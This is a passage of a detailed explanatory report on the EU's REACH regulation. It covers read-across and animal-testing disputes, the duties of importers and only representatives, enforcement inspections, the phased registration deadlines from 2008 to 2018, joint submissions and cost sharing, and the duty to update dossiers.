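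Companies use adaptations most for substances in the highest tonnage band, where REACH requires the most studies. In the 2023 report, adaptations covered about 20% of cases in the lowest band and 59.4% in the highest, which covers chemicals made or imported at 1,000 tonnes or more. Experimental studies rose only from 25.4% to 33.0%. For a high-volume chemical, most of the studies in Annexes VII to X were therefore probably not carried out on the chemical itself. A project for the German Federal Ministry for the Environment had earlier found heavy use of adaptations in 1,814 dossiers in the top band.

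ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for REACH* (2020) put the share of experimental studies at about 27%, and it has risen since. Part of the rise comes from better software for identifying which substance a study tested. But for substances at 100–1,000 tonnes, the share with a prenatal study rose by up to 7.9 percentage points between 2019 and 2022. ECHA attributes this growth in long-term studies mainly to its own demands after it found adaptations inadequate.

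### How often ECHA rejects read-across, and why

The most quoted rejection rate comes from *REACH out-numbered! The future of REACH and animal numbers* (2023), which reports, citing ECHA, that the agency has rejected 75% of read-across in compliance checks. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of dossiers that use read-across for at least one endpoint, which is also about 75%. The rejection rate also can't be applied to all dossiers, because ECHA has concentrated its checks on substances above 100 tonnes, for which the required studies are the hardest to replace.

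Cartlidge lists the usual faults: poor documentation, unclear identity of one or both substances, a weak explanation of why the prediction should hold, and low-quality source studies. When companies rely on a shared breakdown product, as with the two esters, they often fail to show that the breakdown is fast and complete. They may also lack data on the original substance or leave the other breakdown products unidentified. In many cases ECHA can't tell whether the two substances behave alike, because the company has no data on the one it registered.

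Companies succeed more often with testing proposals, in which they offer to test one substance and apply the results to another. Cartlidge cites an analysis in which ECHA accepted about half of the proposals that relied on read-across. Proposals were more likely to succeed if they included "bridging" data, such as short studies on both substances. Those covering a group of similar substances were apparently also more likely to succeed than those covering a single pair.

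A testing proposal promises a new study of good quality, which removes one common ground for rejection, and acceptance is provisional. The difference between the two rates is therefore not a sign that ECHA applies a softer standard to proposals. *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance* (Ball et al., 2016) reports that ECHA had approved, at least in part, 50 of the 81 testing proposals that involved read-across. In many of these decisions, ECHA reminded the registrant that approval of the plan was not approval of the read-across itself. ECHA's decision could also differ by endpoint within one proposal. In one case it accepted a 90-day study on a similar substance but not an earthworm study, and in another it accepted a prenatal study but not a 90-day one.

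ECHA's rule of thumb is that companies should have the more demanding studies for 30–50% of the substances in a high-volume group. Read-across therefore reduces animal testing for these studies but rarely eliminates it, though it can for simpler endpoints. *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements*, a review of non-animal methods, describes a substance for which ECHA did not request a live-animal test for genetic damage because cell tests and data on a similar compound were enough.

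### The dispute over animal tests

Animal-protection groups and industry both want ECHA to accept more alternatives. *REACH out-numbered!* estimates that about 2.9 million animals had been used for reproductive, developmental and repeated-dose studies under REACH by December 2022, with tests on another 1.3 million in preparation. It also estimates that the 2022 revision of the annexes will add between 3.6 and 7.0 million animals. These totals include studies that no valid alternative could have replaced.

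CEFIC wants regulators to explain more fully why they reject read-across and other non-animal methods, according to World Animals Voice's *(EU) REACH revision could increase animal testing, says humane group* (2025). CEFIC also wants REACH to give less weight to hazard and more to exposure. Industry has a financial interest because an accepted adaptation usually costs less than a long animal study, but this does not make its scientific arguments wrong.

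The animal-protection groups also criticise companies. PETA UK complains in *Report Shows Progress on Chemical Tests* that companies still rely mostly on a test that exposes fish to a chemical for 96 hours and counts the deaths, although alternatives with fish cells and computer models exist. It says companies fear rejection and choose the animal test as the easiest way to get approval. Humane World for Animals wants ECHA to make data sharing easier, so that fewer companies leave the joint dossier for a substance and repeat animal tests. In these cases the groups want stricter enforcement of the last-resort rule, not a more lenient ECHA.

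Regulators and environmental groups worry more about gaps in the data. ECHA said in its 2023 report that adaptations "often fail to comply with the legal requirements" and are inadequate to ensure safe use. A dossier can have an entry for every endpoint when nobody has reliably established whether the substance harms the liver or unborn children. The danger is greatest for long-term effects, which are hard to trace to a chemical.

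The 75% rejection rate measures how often companies failed to justify a prediction, not how often the prediction was wrong. Some of the rejected predictions were probably correct. Comparing all the rejected predictions with the results of the animal studies that ECHA then demanded would help settle the dispute. The case for accepting more read-across would be much stronger if they nearly always matched, while ECHA's caution would look justified if the predictions often missed serious effects.

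The standard animal study can also be wrong. Cartlidge gives the example of warfarin, an anticoagulant that harms the unborn. Standard animal tests do not readily detect this effect, but doctors have observed it in people. Regulators classified chemically related substances as harmful to the unborn because those substances block the same enzyme. In this case, read-across protected people better than a new animal test would have.

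Better evidence would not determine how much uncertainty about human health is acceptable in order to spare animals. *Towards non-animal testing in European regulatory toxicology* links the persistence of animal testing to industrialised societies' aim of minimising health risks. Two people could agree that an alternative misses one harmful substance in fifty and still disagree about whether to use it. ECHA accepts that science alone can't settle this and says a fundamental move away from animal tests is ultimately a choice for policymakers.

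CEFIC's request also raises a question of values about who should bear the burden of proof. Under Annex XI, the company must show that its alternative is adequate, and if it fails, it must still provide the standard study. If ECHA had to show that an alternative was inadequate before it could demand a study, authorities would have to make their case with little data, as they did before 2007. Asking ECHA to explain its rejections more clearly would not have this effect, as long as the company still had to prove its case.

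The Commission has since committed to the direction animal-protection groups want. On 1 June 2026 it published a roadmap for phasing out animal testing in 15 areas, including industrial chemicals (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU publishes roadmap to reduce reliance on animal testing*). ECHA has a six-year research contract worth €4.2 million to develop some of the methods this will require. No full revision of REACH is planned, so PETA UK is pressing the Commission to remove animal tests from the REACH annexes instead.

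## How the rule reaches importers, foreign manufacturers and finished goods

EU authorities cannot inspect a paint factory in India or order its owner to test a chemical. REACH therefore places its duties on someone inside the EU. The law defines import as physically bringing goods into the EU's customs territory, and the importer as the person or company established in the EU that is responsible for doing so. Importing counts as placing goods on the market, so "no data, no market" applies to a drum of solvent even if the importer uses all of it in its own plant.

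Brexit showed that a registration's validity depends on where the registrant is based. Registrations made in the United Kingdom became invalid in the EU, according to ECHA's *Forum REF-12 project report* (2025), which covers 2024 import inspections. Companies had to register again or transfer their registrations to a registrant in a member state, although the chemicals and test data had not changed.

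### The importer and the only representative

For importers, the one-tonne threshold applies to each substance, whether it arrives alone or in a mixture. If a company imports 25 tonnes of floor polish and 4% of it is a single ingredient, the company has imported one tonne of that ingredient and has to register it. It also has to register any other ingredient that reaches a tonne across all the products it imports. Polymers are exempt, but an importer of plastic pellets generally has to register the monomers, the small molecules used to make the plastic.

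An importer of a mixture needs the recipe to work out what it must register, but its supplier may treat the recipe as a trade secret. The safety data sheet that comes with a hazardous mixture lists the hazardous ingredients, often with their concentrations given as ranges, but can leave out ingredients with no known hazard, which also need registration. The Commission had justified moving the burden to companies partly by arguing that they knew more about their chemicals than officials did. But the importer may know little more about a mixture than an inspector does, because the company that has this knowledge is outside the EU.

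Under Article 8, a firm outside the EU that manufactures substances, blends mixtures or produces articles can avoid this problem by appointing a firm in the EU as its "only representative". The representative registers the substances and takes on the importers' other duties under REACH. It must have practical experience with chemicals and keep up-to-date records of the quantities imported and the customers supplied. The importers then count as downstream users, like any industrial customer of an EU manufacturer. They do not have to register, so the foreign supplier has to reveal its recipe only to the representative.

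An only representative also has to add up the volumes it covers, which limits how far imports can be split to stay in the lowest tonnage band. If twenty importers each buy 9 tonnes from one manufacturer with an only representative, the representative has to register the full 180 tonnes. But appointing a representative is voluntary, so a manufacturer can avoid the larger data package by leaving registration to its customers.

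The arrangement works only if the representative is a real business. ECHA reported that inspectors in an early inspection project found "ghost" representatives that existed only as an address. Fining such a firm achieves little, and authorities cannot reach the manufacturer behind it.

Results were better in 2019. ECHA's *REF-7 project report on registration duties* (2020) covers checks on 49 only representatives. Of these, 40 met the legal requirements, the information on five was inconclusive, and four did not comply, all of which lacked up-to-date records of their customers. Inspectors also looked at 292 substances for which a company relied on a representative's registration. For 47 of them, they found no notice from the foreign manufacturer confirming the arrangement. One company said that a representative had registered its substance, but inspectors could not link the registration to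 what the company had imported.

### Substances in articles

REACH requires much less for articles. Under Article 7, a company that produces or imports articles must register a substance in them only if the articles are designed to release it, as the scented toy is, and contain more than one tonne of it a year in total. The softener in a vinyl shower curtain doesn't have to be registered under this rule, even if some of it evaporates or rubs off. ECHA can also require registration if it has grounds to suspect that a substance escapes from an article and poses a risk.

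An importer's registration duties therefore depend partly on whether a product counts as an article or a mixture. An ink cartridge, for example, counts as a container with a mixture inside, so its importer must register the ingredients of the ink. In 2019 inspectors found a company that had missed a registration because it mistook a mixture in a container for an article.

Further duties apply to substances of very high concern once they are on the official candidate list, which has 253 entries according to CIRS Group. None of these duties involves new tests. If a listed substance makes up more than 0.1% of an article by weight, the supplier must give business customers enough information to use the article safely, including at least the name of the substance. It must give consumers the same information within 45 days of a request. The producer or importer must also notify ECHA if its articles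 contain more than one tonne of the substance a year in total, unless it can rule out exposure or someone has already registered the substance for that use. Since January 2021, EU waste law has also required suppliers to enter such articles in an ECHA database.

For years, authorities disagreed about whether the 0.1% threshold applied to a whole product or to each of its components. Suppose a 15-kilogram bicycle has two rubber grips that weigh 120 grams together and contain 10% of a listed softener. The 12 grams of softener make up 10% of the grips but only 0.08% of the bicycle. The Commission and ECHA applied the threshold to the whole product, so the importer would have had no duties. France and several other member states applied it to each component.

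Two French retail federations challenged their government's view, and a French court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In September 2015, in Case C-106/14, the Court ruled that the 0.1% threshold applies to each component. REACH defines an article as an object whose shape, surface or design determines its function more than its chemical composition does. The Court reasoned that a grip still fits this definition once it is on a bicycle.

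The bicycle importer must therefore tell its customers about the softener however few bicycles it sells. It must notify ECHA only above about 83,000 bicycles a year, when the grips together contain more than one tonne of softener. Under the ruling, an importer must check every component to determine whether it has to notify, while an EU producer need check only the articles it makes or assembles itself, because the producers or importers of the parts it buys have their own notification duty.

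### One softener, two routes to the same customer

Suppose a factory in Belgium uses 50 tonnes of a softener a year to make shower curtains, and a retailer imports identical curtains that contain another 50 tonnes. Their duties under REACH depend on the softener's legal status.

| Status of the softener | Belgian factory | Retailer that imports the curtains |
|---|---|---|
| No special status | Needs a registered softener, with data under Annexes VII and VIII and a chemical safety report | No registration |
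| On the candidate list and above 0.1% of the curtain | The same, and must inform customers | Must inform customers, and must notify ECHA unless an exception applies |
| On the list of substances that need authorisation | Also needs permission for this use | No permission, because the use took place abroad |
| Restricted in curtains | May not sell the curtains | May not sell the curtains |

Part of this difference is justified, because registration data and safety reports protect workers who handle the pure softener, and the retailer has no such workers in the EU. But a family that buys the imported curtain has the same exposure as one that buys the Belgian curtain. The price the Belgian factory pays for the softener also includes the cost of registration, which its foreign competitor doesn't have to pay. If the softener later needs authorisation, a manufacturer can lawfully move production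 abroad, keep using the softener and still sell to EU customers.

REACH addresses the gap through restrictions, which apply equally to imported and EU-made goods. Once companies need authorisation to use a substance, ECHA must consider whether its presence in articles poses a risk and, if so, prepare a restriction. An authority therefore still has to show that a substance in finished goods poses a risk, and nobody has to supply data before the goods go on sale. Requiring registration for everything in an imported article would close the gap, but a furniture retailer would then have to trace hundreds of chemicals through suppliers it has never dealt with.

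### Two inspection projects

The first project, REF-7, ran from January to December 2019, soon after the last registration deadline for existing chemicals. Inspectors in 28 countries visited or examined the files of 813 companies and made 1,420 checks on individual substances. Registration was required in 1,193 cases and missing in 77 (6.5%) of them. Including other faults, such as out-of-date dossiers, inspectors found breaches in 180 cases (15%). By the time they reported, authorities had imposed 17 fines and passed 36 cases to prosecutors, though written advice was the most common response.

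Nearly all the missing registrations were for imports. ECHA counted 65 breaches of the general duty to register in 468 checks on importers, but only two in 495 checks on manufacturers. A manufacturer almost certainly knows which chemicals it makes, and it has a fixed site that inspectors can visit.

The second project, REF-12, looked only at imports. In 2024, inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks, of which 1,211 concerned registration. The duty to register applied in 803 of these cases, and 146 substances (18%) failed, almost always because nobody had registered them. The failure rate was 7% for substances imported on their own and 32% for substances in mixtures.

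Registrations by only representatives account for almost all of that gap. Importers had themselves registered 37% of the substances that arrived alone and 38% of those in mixtures. The shares registered by only representatives were 56% and 30% respectively. One possible reason is that a foreign blender buys its ingredients from several manufacturers, and each company in the chain may assume that another has dealt with REACH.

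*ECHA* (2025), Textination's repost of the agency's press release, says importers of mixtures with unregistered substances often did not know what substances they were selling. ECHA adds that importers may also have been unwilling to comply. The inspectors did not measure how often each explanation applied, and an importer caught without a registration has good reason to claim not to have known.

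### How targeting affects the rates

Neither project used a random sample. National authorities chose which companies and substances to inspect in 2019, and in 2024 they looked for imports likely to break the rules. About one in three substances in the inspected mixtures lacked a registration, but that share can't be applied to all imported mixtures. The overall share is probably lower if the inspectors succeeded in targeting likely violations.

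The results also varied with the inspection method. Inspectors found a breach in 14% of registration checks, both when they chose cases from customs data and when they worked alongside customs officers. They found none in 87 checks on shipments that customs had stopped because they matched a risk profile. Breaches were most common for substances from Türkiye (38 of 80) and the United Kingdom (25 of 89), and much less common for those from the United States (4 of 61). With samples this small, one unrepresentative batch of shipments could shift a country's rate considerably.

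Some other errors lead inspectors to undercount missing registrations. In 2019 inspectors noted that 62 companies lacked compulsory registrations but reported only some of the missing ones, so ECHA thought the real rate of non-compliance might be higher. Customs codes also identify products only broadly, so an inspector who reads "cleaning product" on a declaration doesn't see the ingredients and can easily miss an unregistered one.

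Missing registrations made up 3% of checks in a 2014 project, 6.5% in 2019 and 18% in 2024, but these shares aren't directly comparable because the earlier projects also covered EU manufacturers, as ECHA staff pointed out on the agency's podcast. In 2019, there were 468 checks on importers and 237 in which an only representative had registered the substance for the importing company. Dividing the 65 breaches by these 705 checks gives a fairer baseline of about 9%. This figure is rough, because some companies had several roles and some substances were exempt. It suggests that the rate for imports doubled between the two projects instead of almost tripling, and better targeting may explain some of the remaining increase.

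### Checks on finished goods

The 2024 project did not cover the Article 7 duties for substances in articles. Inspectors instead checked whether finished goods complied with restrictions, and 196 of 1,168 articles (17%) failed. Two thirds of the articles were jewellery, and 18% of the jewellery broke a limit on nickel, lead or cadmium. Seven of 28 checks on parts of radio-controlled cars found asbestos. Restricted softeners exceeded the limit in 10 of 60 pairs of plastic shoes and in four of nine PVC bath accessories, such as bath mats.

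Jewellery dominated partly because an X-ray device can screen for metals within minutes. No comparably quick test exists for softeners, and laboratory analysis is expensive. Customs must also release a suspended shipment unless the inspectors ask within four working days to keep it on hold. In Sweden alone, customs and the chemicals agency together stopped more than 40,000 items at the border in 2024, according to Hedlund (2026), *EU gemensamt projekt om Reach och import (REF-12)*.

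Border checks are effective when inspectors make them before goods clear customs. Customs never released 88% of the non-compliant goods examined at that stage, and released another 8% only after the importer had corrected the fault. But 80% of the registration checks used customs data that inspectors had requested, which did not delay clearance, so many of the unregistered substances inspectors found had already entered the market.

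### The growing share of importers, and online sales

Importers and only representatives now account for 81% of registrations, according to CIRS Group's summary of ECHA's June 2026 report on the years 2021 to 2025. EU manufacturers' share has fallen, though they still make 45% of registrations for new substances. In *ECHA*, the trade association European Outdoor Group relays the interpretation that more substances are coming from abroad.

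That is plausible, but the share is measured in registrations, not tonnes. A chemical with one EU manufacturer and ten importers can have eleven registrations, even if the manufacturer supplies most of the market. Brexit probably also contributed, since a British manufacturer that used to register in its own name now needs an importer or an only representative to do so. Most registrants are now companies that did not make the chemical, or that act for a manufacturer outside the EU.

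Online sales can remove even this intermediary. Suppose 100,000 people in the EU each order a half-kilogram bottle of floor polish directly from a seller in Asia. If the polish contains 4% of an unregistered ingredient, two tonnes of the ingredient enter the EU, but each customer imports only 20 grams. Unless the seller ships through a warehouse or importer in the EU, no company there comes near the one-tonne threshold, and inspectors have no registrant to pursue. A restriction would still apply to the polish, but enforcing it would require finding and testing the parcels.

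CIRS Group lists online chemical sales among the areas where inspections between 2021 and 2025 found high rates of non-compliance. ECHA recommends that member states do more to inform importers about their duties, especially for goods usually bought online, such as cheap jewellery. This may help with retailers that import in bulk, but it does nothing about parcels that foreign sellers post straight to customers.

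## Registering existing chemicals from 2008 to 2018

When the duty to register took effect on 1 June 2008, companies could not produce the missing data on tens of thousands of existing chemicals at once. A strict "no data, no market" rule would have halted much of the EU's chemical trade that day. Lawmakers therefore gave companies up to ten years to register, on condition that they told ECHA during 2008 which chemicals they might register, a step known as pre-registration.

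### Pre-registration in 2008

A company sent ECHA a few details about itself and each substance, but no test results. In return, it could keep selling the substance until 2010, 2013 or 2018 (European Rubber Journal, *ECHA publishes list of pre-registered substances*, 2008). A company that missed the 1 December deadline had to stop making or importing the substance until it had submitted a full dossier (ECHA, *Companies submitted over 2 million pre-registrations by the deadline*, 2008). An importer of 50 tonnes a year of an old solvent could therefore sell it lawfully, without supplying any hazard data, for ten years after the duty to register began.

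The European Commission had expected 180,000 to 200,000 pre-registrations, according to Chemistry World's *The EU's massive Reach scheme for the registration, evaluation and authorisation*. ECHA's *List of pre-registered substances published* (2008) gives a total of about 2.75 million, from 65,000 companies and for about 150,000 substances. The number of substances was five times the number of existing chemicals thought to be on sale above one tonne a year. Companies had pre-registered every entry in the old inventory, including chemicals that nobody traded any more. They had also pre-registered some things that were not chemicals, such as "shoes".

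An ECHA spokesman told Chemistry World that several companies had pre-registered all existing substances, and that others had pre-registered a substance their suppliers or customers had already covered. BASF, with about 8,000 products, made around 40,000 pre-registrations, mainly because it produced similar products in Europe and also reimported them. The distributor Azelis pre-registered more than 100,000 chemicals so that none of its mixtures could become illegal. This made sense for the companies, because an unnecessary entry cost very little and a missing one could stop sales.

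ECHA tried to limit bulk pre-registration while the pre-registration period was still open. After two companies had pre-registered the entire inventory, it capped each bulk file at 10,000 substances unless a company obtained prior approval (ECHA, 2008). According to Cosmetics & Toiletries, ECHA also asked companies to pre-register only what they intended to register, because the surplus entries made it unmanageable to bring together the real registrants of a substance. The final list was a poor record of which chemicals were on the market.

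After the closing date, a company that reached one tonne a year for the first time could still make a "late pre-registration" and benefit from the later deadlines (ECHA, *List of pre-registered substances to be published by 1 January*, 2008). Companies made an average of more than 19,000 late pre-registrations a year between 2011 and 2015. The option ended in May 2017.

### The three deadlines

The counts in the table come from ECHA (2011), *REACH 2013* (ECHA, 2013) and *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (ECHA, 2018). The 2010 criteria come from Agence Europe's *First phase of REACH a definite success*.

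| Deadline | Existing chemicals due, by yearly volume per company | Dossiers submitted | Registration numbers granted about three months later | Substances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more; 100 tonnes or more if very toxic to aquatic life; 1 tonne or more if known to cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm | 20,723 | 20,175 | 3,483 |
| 31 May 2013 | 100–1,000 tonnes | 9,084 | 9,030 | 2,998 not registered before |
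| 31 May 2018 | 1–100 tonnes | 33,363 | 32,515 | 10,708, of which 7,462 not registered before |

ECHA (2010) gave a higher figure of 24,675 dossiers just after the first deadline, probably because it included some that were not yet due or were for new substances.

Each deadline brought in fewer substances or dossiers than ECHA had expected. For the 2010 deadline, it had planned for 4,700 existing chemicals, according to Chemistry World's *For the European chemical industry, 2010 was all about registration*. Companies did not register some 1,500 substances that they had said they would (analysed in ECHA, 2011). In 2013 they did not register 933 of the 3,103 substances they had announced, but did register 828 that they had not announced. For 2018 ECHA had estimated 60,000 dossiers and received just over half that.

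By June 2018, 13,620 companies had registered 21,551 substances, according to Little Pro (2018). The White Paper had assumed about 30,000 existing chemicals. The 21,551 included about 5,300 substances that companies had notified as new under the old law, so the shortfall among existing chemicals was larger than these figures suggest.

The original estimate may have been too high, or companies may have withdrawn chemicals, cut volumes to below a tonne, or kept selling without registering. Illegal sales by EU manufacturers probably explain little of the shortfall, since nearly all the missing registrations that inspectors found in 2019 were for imports. ECHA's *Report on the Operation of REACH and CLP 2016* (2016; CLP is the EU's law on classifying and labelling chemicals) found no sign of the feared wave of withdrawals, but added that the full effect would be clear only after 2018. In ICIS's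 *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as REACH passes final milestone* (2018), Mercedes Vinas of ECHA said that sectors far down the supply chain, such as aerospace, would learn only later that year whether someone had registered the substances they needed.

ECHA had also expected many small firms to register for the last deadline. More small and medium-sized companies registered than in 2013, but their share of registrants fell from 34% to 25%. Some of that fall may reflect more honest declarations, because small firms pay lower fees and ECHA found after the first deadline that many companies had claimed the wrong size.

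### The completeness check

Before a company received a registration number, its dossier had to pass a completeness check. Since 2016 the check has worked as follows:

1. The company enters its data in IUCLID, ECHA's free dossier software. A tool called the Validation Assistant lets it run the automatic part of the check in advance.
2. The company submits the dossier online. ECHA's system looks for an entry in every required part, and the company pays a fee.
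3. Certain entries, such as a reason for omitting a study, send the dossier to ECHA's staff for manual verification.
4. If something is missing, ECHA gives the company a deadline to supply it.
5. ECHA issues a registration number if the dossier is complete. If the company fails to complete it in time, ECHA rejects it.

Until June 2016 the check was entirely automated. The software could verify that a field contained text, but not that the text made sense, so a registrant could pass an information requirement by entering something irrelevant. ECHA would have struggled to read every dossier anyway, because it received 15,366 in the last two months before the 2010 deadline and had three months by law to check them, or roughly 250 every working day.

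ECHA rejected very few dossiers. It had sent 26 rejection letters by March 2011, about one for every 800 dossiers. In 2013 it had rejected or was about to reject 37 dossiers, all because of unpaid fees. By September 2018 the share of rejections had reached about 1%. ECHA allowed another 477 dossiers from the 2018 deadline to be incomplete. Companies had asked for more time under a scheme agreed with industry, nearly always because their Annex VII or VIII data were not ready.

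ECHA staff found more faults when they checked dossiers manually. Teknoscienze's *REACH News* reports the first results. Staff examined 1,653 dossiers, a third of those submitted, and asked for improvements in 329 (20%). The most common problem was the identity of the substance (180 dossiers), followed by the reasons for omitting data (136). Of the companies asked for improvements, 95% passed at the second attempt. EcoMundo's *4 registration dossiers revoked by ECHA* (2017) reports that ECHA also demanded more than 140 missing results for 39 older registrations whose owners had said a study was not ready. The agency received adequate updates for 35.

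The manual step is still light. ECHA told companies that its staff would look for reasons that were "manifestly irrelevant", and even the weak read-across for the floor polish ester would pass that test. All the 2010 dossiers that ECHA examined in compliance checks had passed the completeness check, but by the end of 2013 it had found 69% of them non-compliant, according to *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*. ECHA had chosen most of the dossiers it checked because they appeared to have faults.

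### One substance, one registration

REACH requires companies that register the same substance to do so jointly. Without this rule, twenty companies might each pay for the same fish test, and laboratories would use twenty times as many fish.

After pre-registration, ECHA's system grouped the companies that had entered the same substance. These companies first had to confirm that their substances were the same, since two products with the same name can differ in composition. They could then form a substance information exchange forum, or SIEF, to compare the studies they owned and agree on how to fill gaps in the data. One company, the lead registrant, submitted the shared hazard data for everyone. Each of the others submitted its own details and bought a "letter of access", which entitled it to rely on the shared data.

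Some forums had more than 2,000 members in 2008, but most members never registered. For the 2013 deadline, joint submissions had an average of 2.9 members besides the lead registrant. Large chemical companies were lead registrants for some substances and ordinary members for others. The French producer Arkema registered 425 substances over the ten years and was lead registrant for about 50 dossiers (Arkema 2018).

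The forums formally ended in June 2018, but the duty to share data and costs did not. A company that wants to register a substance today sends ECHA an inquiry and receives the contact details of the existing registrants.

### How companies divide the costs

Under REACH, a company has to pay only for the data its own tonnage band requires. If companies cannot agree on how to divide a cost, they share it equally. But many small firms received a single price for a letter of access and could not tell what it covered. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9, adopted in January 2016, therefore requires registrants to itemise their costs and to separate study costs from administrative costs. They must also agree on how to refund earlier payers when a new company joins.

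Suppose four companies sell the same solvent. The tests cost what the White Paper estimated, €85,000 for Annexes VII and VIII and another €250,000 for Annex IX, and running the forum costs €40,000.

| Company | Yearly volume | Annexes VII and VIII | Annex IX | Administration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lead registrant) | 500 tonnes | €21,250 | €125,000 | €10,000 | €156,250 |
| B | 200 tonnes | €21,250 | €125,000 | €10,000 | €156,250 |
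| C | 50 tonnes | €21,250 | None | €10,000 | €31,250 |
| D | 20 tonnes | €21,250 | None | €10,000 | €31,250 |

On their own, A and B would each have spent €335,000 on tests, and C and D €85,000 each. If A had instead charged everyone a quarter of the total, C would have paid €93,750, more than its own tests would have cost. C can see from an itemised bill that it is paying for Annex IX studies it does not need. If a fifth company then joins at 30 tonnes, it pays €25,000, and each of the first four gets €6,250 back.

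Administration makes up 32% of C's bill. In disputes that companies brought to ECHA, the average share was around 30% in 2010 and over 40% in 2013. Companies that go to ECHA probably have worse terms than most, so these averages may not hold for letters of access in general.

Article 25 of REACH lets any registrant use study summaries for free once 12 years have passed since their submission. Summaries submitted in November 2010 became free to use in November 2022, although a newcomer still has to pay for more recent studies.

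### Disputes over data

A newcomer negotiates from a weak position because it cannot lawfully repeat an existing animal test and cannot sell one tonne or more a year without the data. The data's owners could therefore demand almost any price, so REACH lets the newcomer take a dispute to ECHA, which examines whether each side has made every effort to agree. If only the newcomer has, ECHA lets it refer to the data, and the owners can claim payment in a national court. If the newcomer has not tried hard enough, it must keep negotiating.

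Companies had brought only 46 such disputes by the end of 2015, fewer than one for every hundred joint submissions. A third ended without a decision, mostly because the two sides settled. Newcomers won about half of the rest. ECHA accepted that it could not tell whether the low number reflected good cooperation or underuse of the procedure. There are signs of underuse. Groups of more than 70 companies joined in some disputes, and ECHA's helpdesk received almost 1,000 questions about managing forums before the 2013 deadline. A small firm that needs a registration number within weeks may also prefer an unfair price to a long dispute.

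### Opting out

A company can opt out of some or all of the data in the joint dossier and submit its own information. It must give one of three reasons, and its registration must remain formally attached to the joint one. By 2016 companies had done so in 1,075 cases. In 774 of them (72%) they disagreed with the lead registrant's choice of information, in 213 they said sharing would cost too much, and in 88 they wanted to protect confidential information.

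Disagreement over data can be a good reason to opt out. If the lead registrant relies on a poor study, a conscientious company may want to submit a better one. But a company can also opt out to avoid paying for a letter of access, and fill its own dossier with weak adaptations. CIRS's *ECHA has Completed Compliance Checks for 50% more REACH Dossiers in 2019* reports that ECHA increased its checks on separate dossiers in 2019 to see whether the companies' reasons were valid.

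In 2025 ECHA checked 13 opt-out dossiers on 11 substances and found almost all non-compliant, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). The sample is very small, and ECHA chose these dossiers because the companies had left the joint submission, so it cannot be used to estimate the non-compliance rate for all opt-outs. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies mostly opt out to submit better data.

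Some companies went further and ignored the joint submission, which is a breach. In 2016, ECHA counted 244 full registrations of this kind, on about 2% of substances, and another 449 for intermediates, which are chemicals used up in making other chemicals. Those companies gained a market advantage over competitors that had paid for data. ECHA's submission system has since accepted only one registration per substance, and other companies must join it.

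### Responsibility within a joint dossier

Joint registration can weaken the link between selling a chemical and understanding it. Each member is responsible for its own registration, but one that has bought a letter of access does not have to submit the full data, and since 2016 it has been able to complete its part in an online form. It has little need to read the studies it paid for. Mariano Alessio Verni, who coordinated a consortium of fertiliser producers, said in 2012 that smaller companies usually hired consultants, so the discussion took place between consultants rather than companies.

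The lead registrant has its own reasons to do little. To commission a better study, it has to persuade every member to pay again, and the study may reveal a hazard that reduces everyone's sales. Leaving the gap unfilled gives no competitor in the group an advantage, because all their registrations share it.

It is unclear how many members fail to check the lead registrant's work. At the 2018 deadline, only 16 applicants asked ECHA for special treatment because they depended on a lead registrant, and ECHA accepted eight of the requests. Outright failure by a lead therefore seems to have been rare. Given the results for opt-outs, separate dossiers would not obviously be better, and they would cost far more and use far more animals. The risk in pooling is that one company's poor judgement affects the whole market for a chemical instead of one supplier's share.

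### Costs and the complaints of small firms

Most of the cost of registration comes from gathering and producing data, and ECHA's fees are a minor part. The total can be considerable for a large company. At the White Paper's average of €70,000 per substance, Arkema's 425 registrations would have cost about €30 million if it had shared none of the costs. This is a rough estimate, because many of its substances were in the more expensive bands and it shared the cost of others.

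Small firms complained more about the terms for joining joint registrations than about testing itself. They had fewer staff to follow negotiations, which were often in a foreign language, and other registrants typically asked for the full price of a letter of access at once. Administrative costs also exceeded the Commission's forecasts, which were made when the bill still left joint registration voluntary.

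ECHA replied that lower tonnages needed less data and that companies had had years to spread the expense. But it acknowledged that most would decide only in late 2016 or 2017 whether to register for 2018, so they would have to find the money quickly. It also cited a Commission document on competition law stating that a price that seems high is not necessarily excessive. The Commission cut fees for small firms in 2013, but this saved them only €650,000 in total, about the price of eight of the €85,000 test packages. Member states could offer more help, up to €200,000 per company over three years.

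ECHA's practical support probably helped more than the lower fees. The agency translated its submission system into 23 languages, wrote guides for managers without scientific training, and worked with individual sectors. Producers of essential oils, many of them family farmers, had strongly objected to the rules on identifying a substance, which suit a pure chemical better than a plant extract. ECHA, the Commission and the industry spent about a year on guidelines for these producers. In 2018 two lavender extracts were among the most frequently registered substances, with 210 registrations between them.

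In a 2015 survey of companies for the Commission, 68% of respondents said REACH had improved their knowledge of the chemicals they used. This is their own assessment, and the survey took place before the registration deadline for most low-volume chemicals.

### The duty to update

A substance's volume, uses and known hazards can change after registrants submit its dossier. Article 22 of REACH therefore requires them to update the dossier on their own initiative, for example when output moves into a higher tonnage band or a new study shows a hazard.

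By 2016, companies had not updated 64% of the registrations submitted since 2008, or about 29,000 dossiers. Not all of these were in breach, since some substances had no relevant changes and many dossiers were less than three years old. ECHA could directly link over 30% of the updates it received to letters it had sent to registrants, and another 8% to decisions by authorities. It concluded that REACH gave companies too little incentive to update unprompted.

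A study that ECHA commissioned found that some companies did not know they had to update their dossiers or lacked the resources to do so, and that others were unsure who was responsible (reported by Hammon, in *Ongoing Dossier Updates Seen As Big REACH For Industry*). Such uncertainty is unsurprising when a group owns the data and the lead registrant holds the dossier. Companies also gain little by reporting a new hazard early, because the update may lead to a stricter label or a restriction, while an outdated dossier has no effect on sales unless an authority notices it.

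The original law required updates "without undue delay" but set no deadline. ECHA asked for a binding deadline in 2016, and since December 2020 Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1435 has given registrants between three and twelve months, depending on the change. The deadlines make a late update easier to prove, but an inspector still has to discover that something changed. According to a summary reposted by Certifico (2026), ECHA's June 2026 review of 2021 to 2025 still lists a lack of timely updates among the obstacles to evaluating chemicals and managing their risks.

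## What the first ten years of checks found

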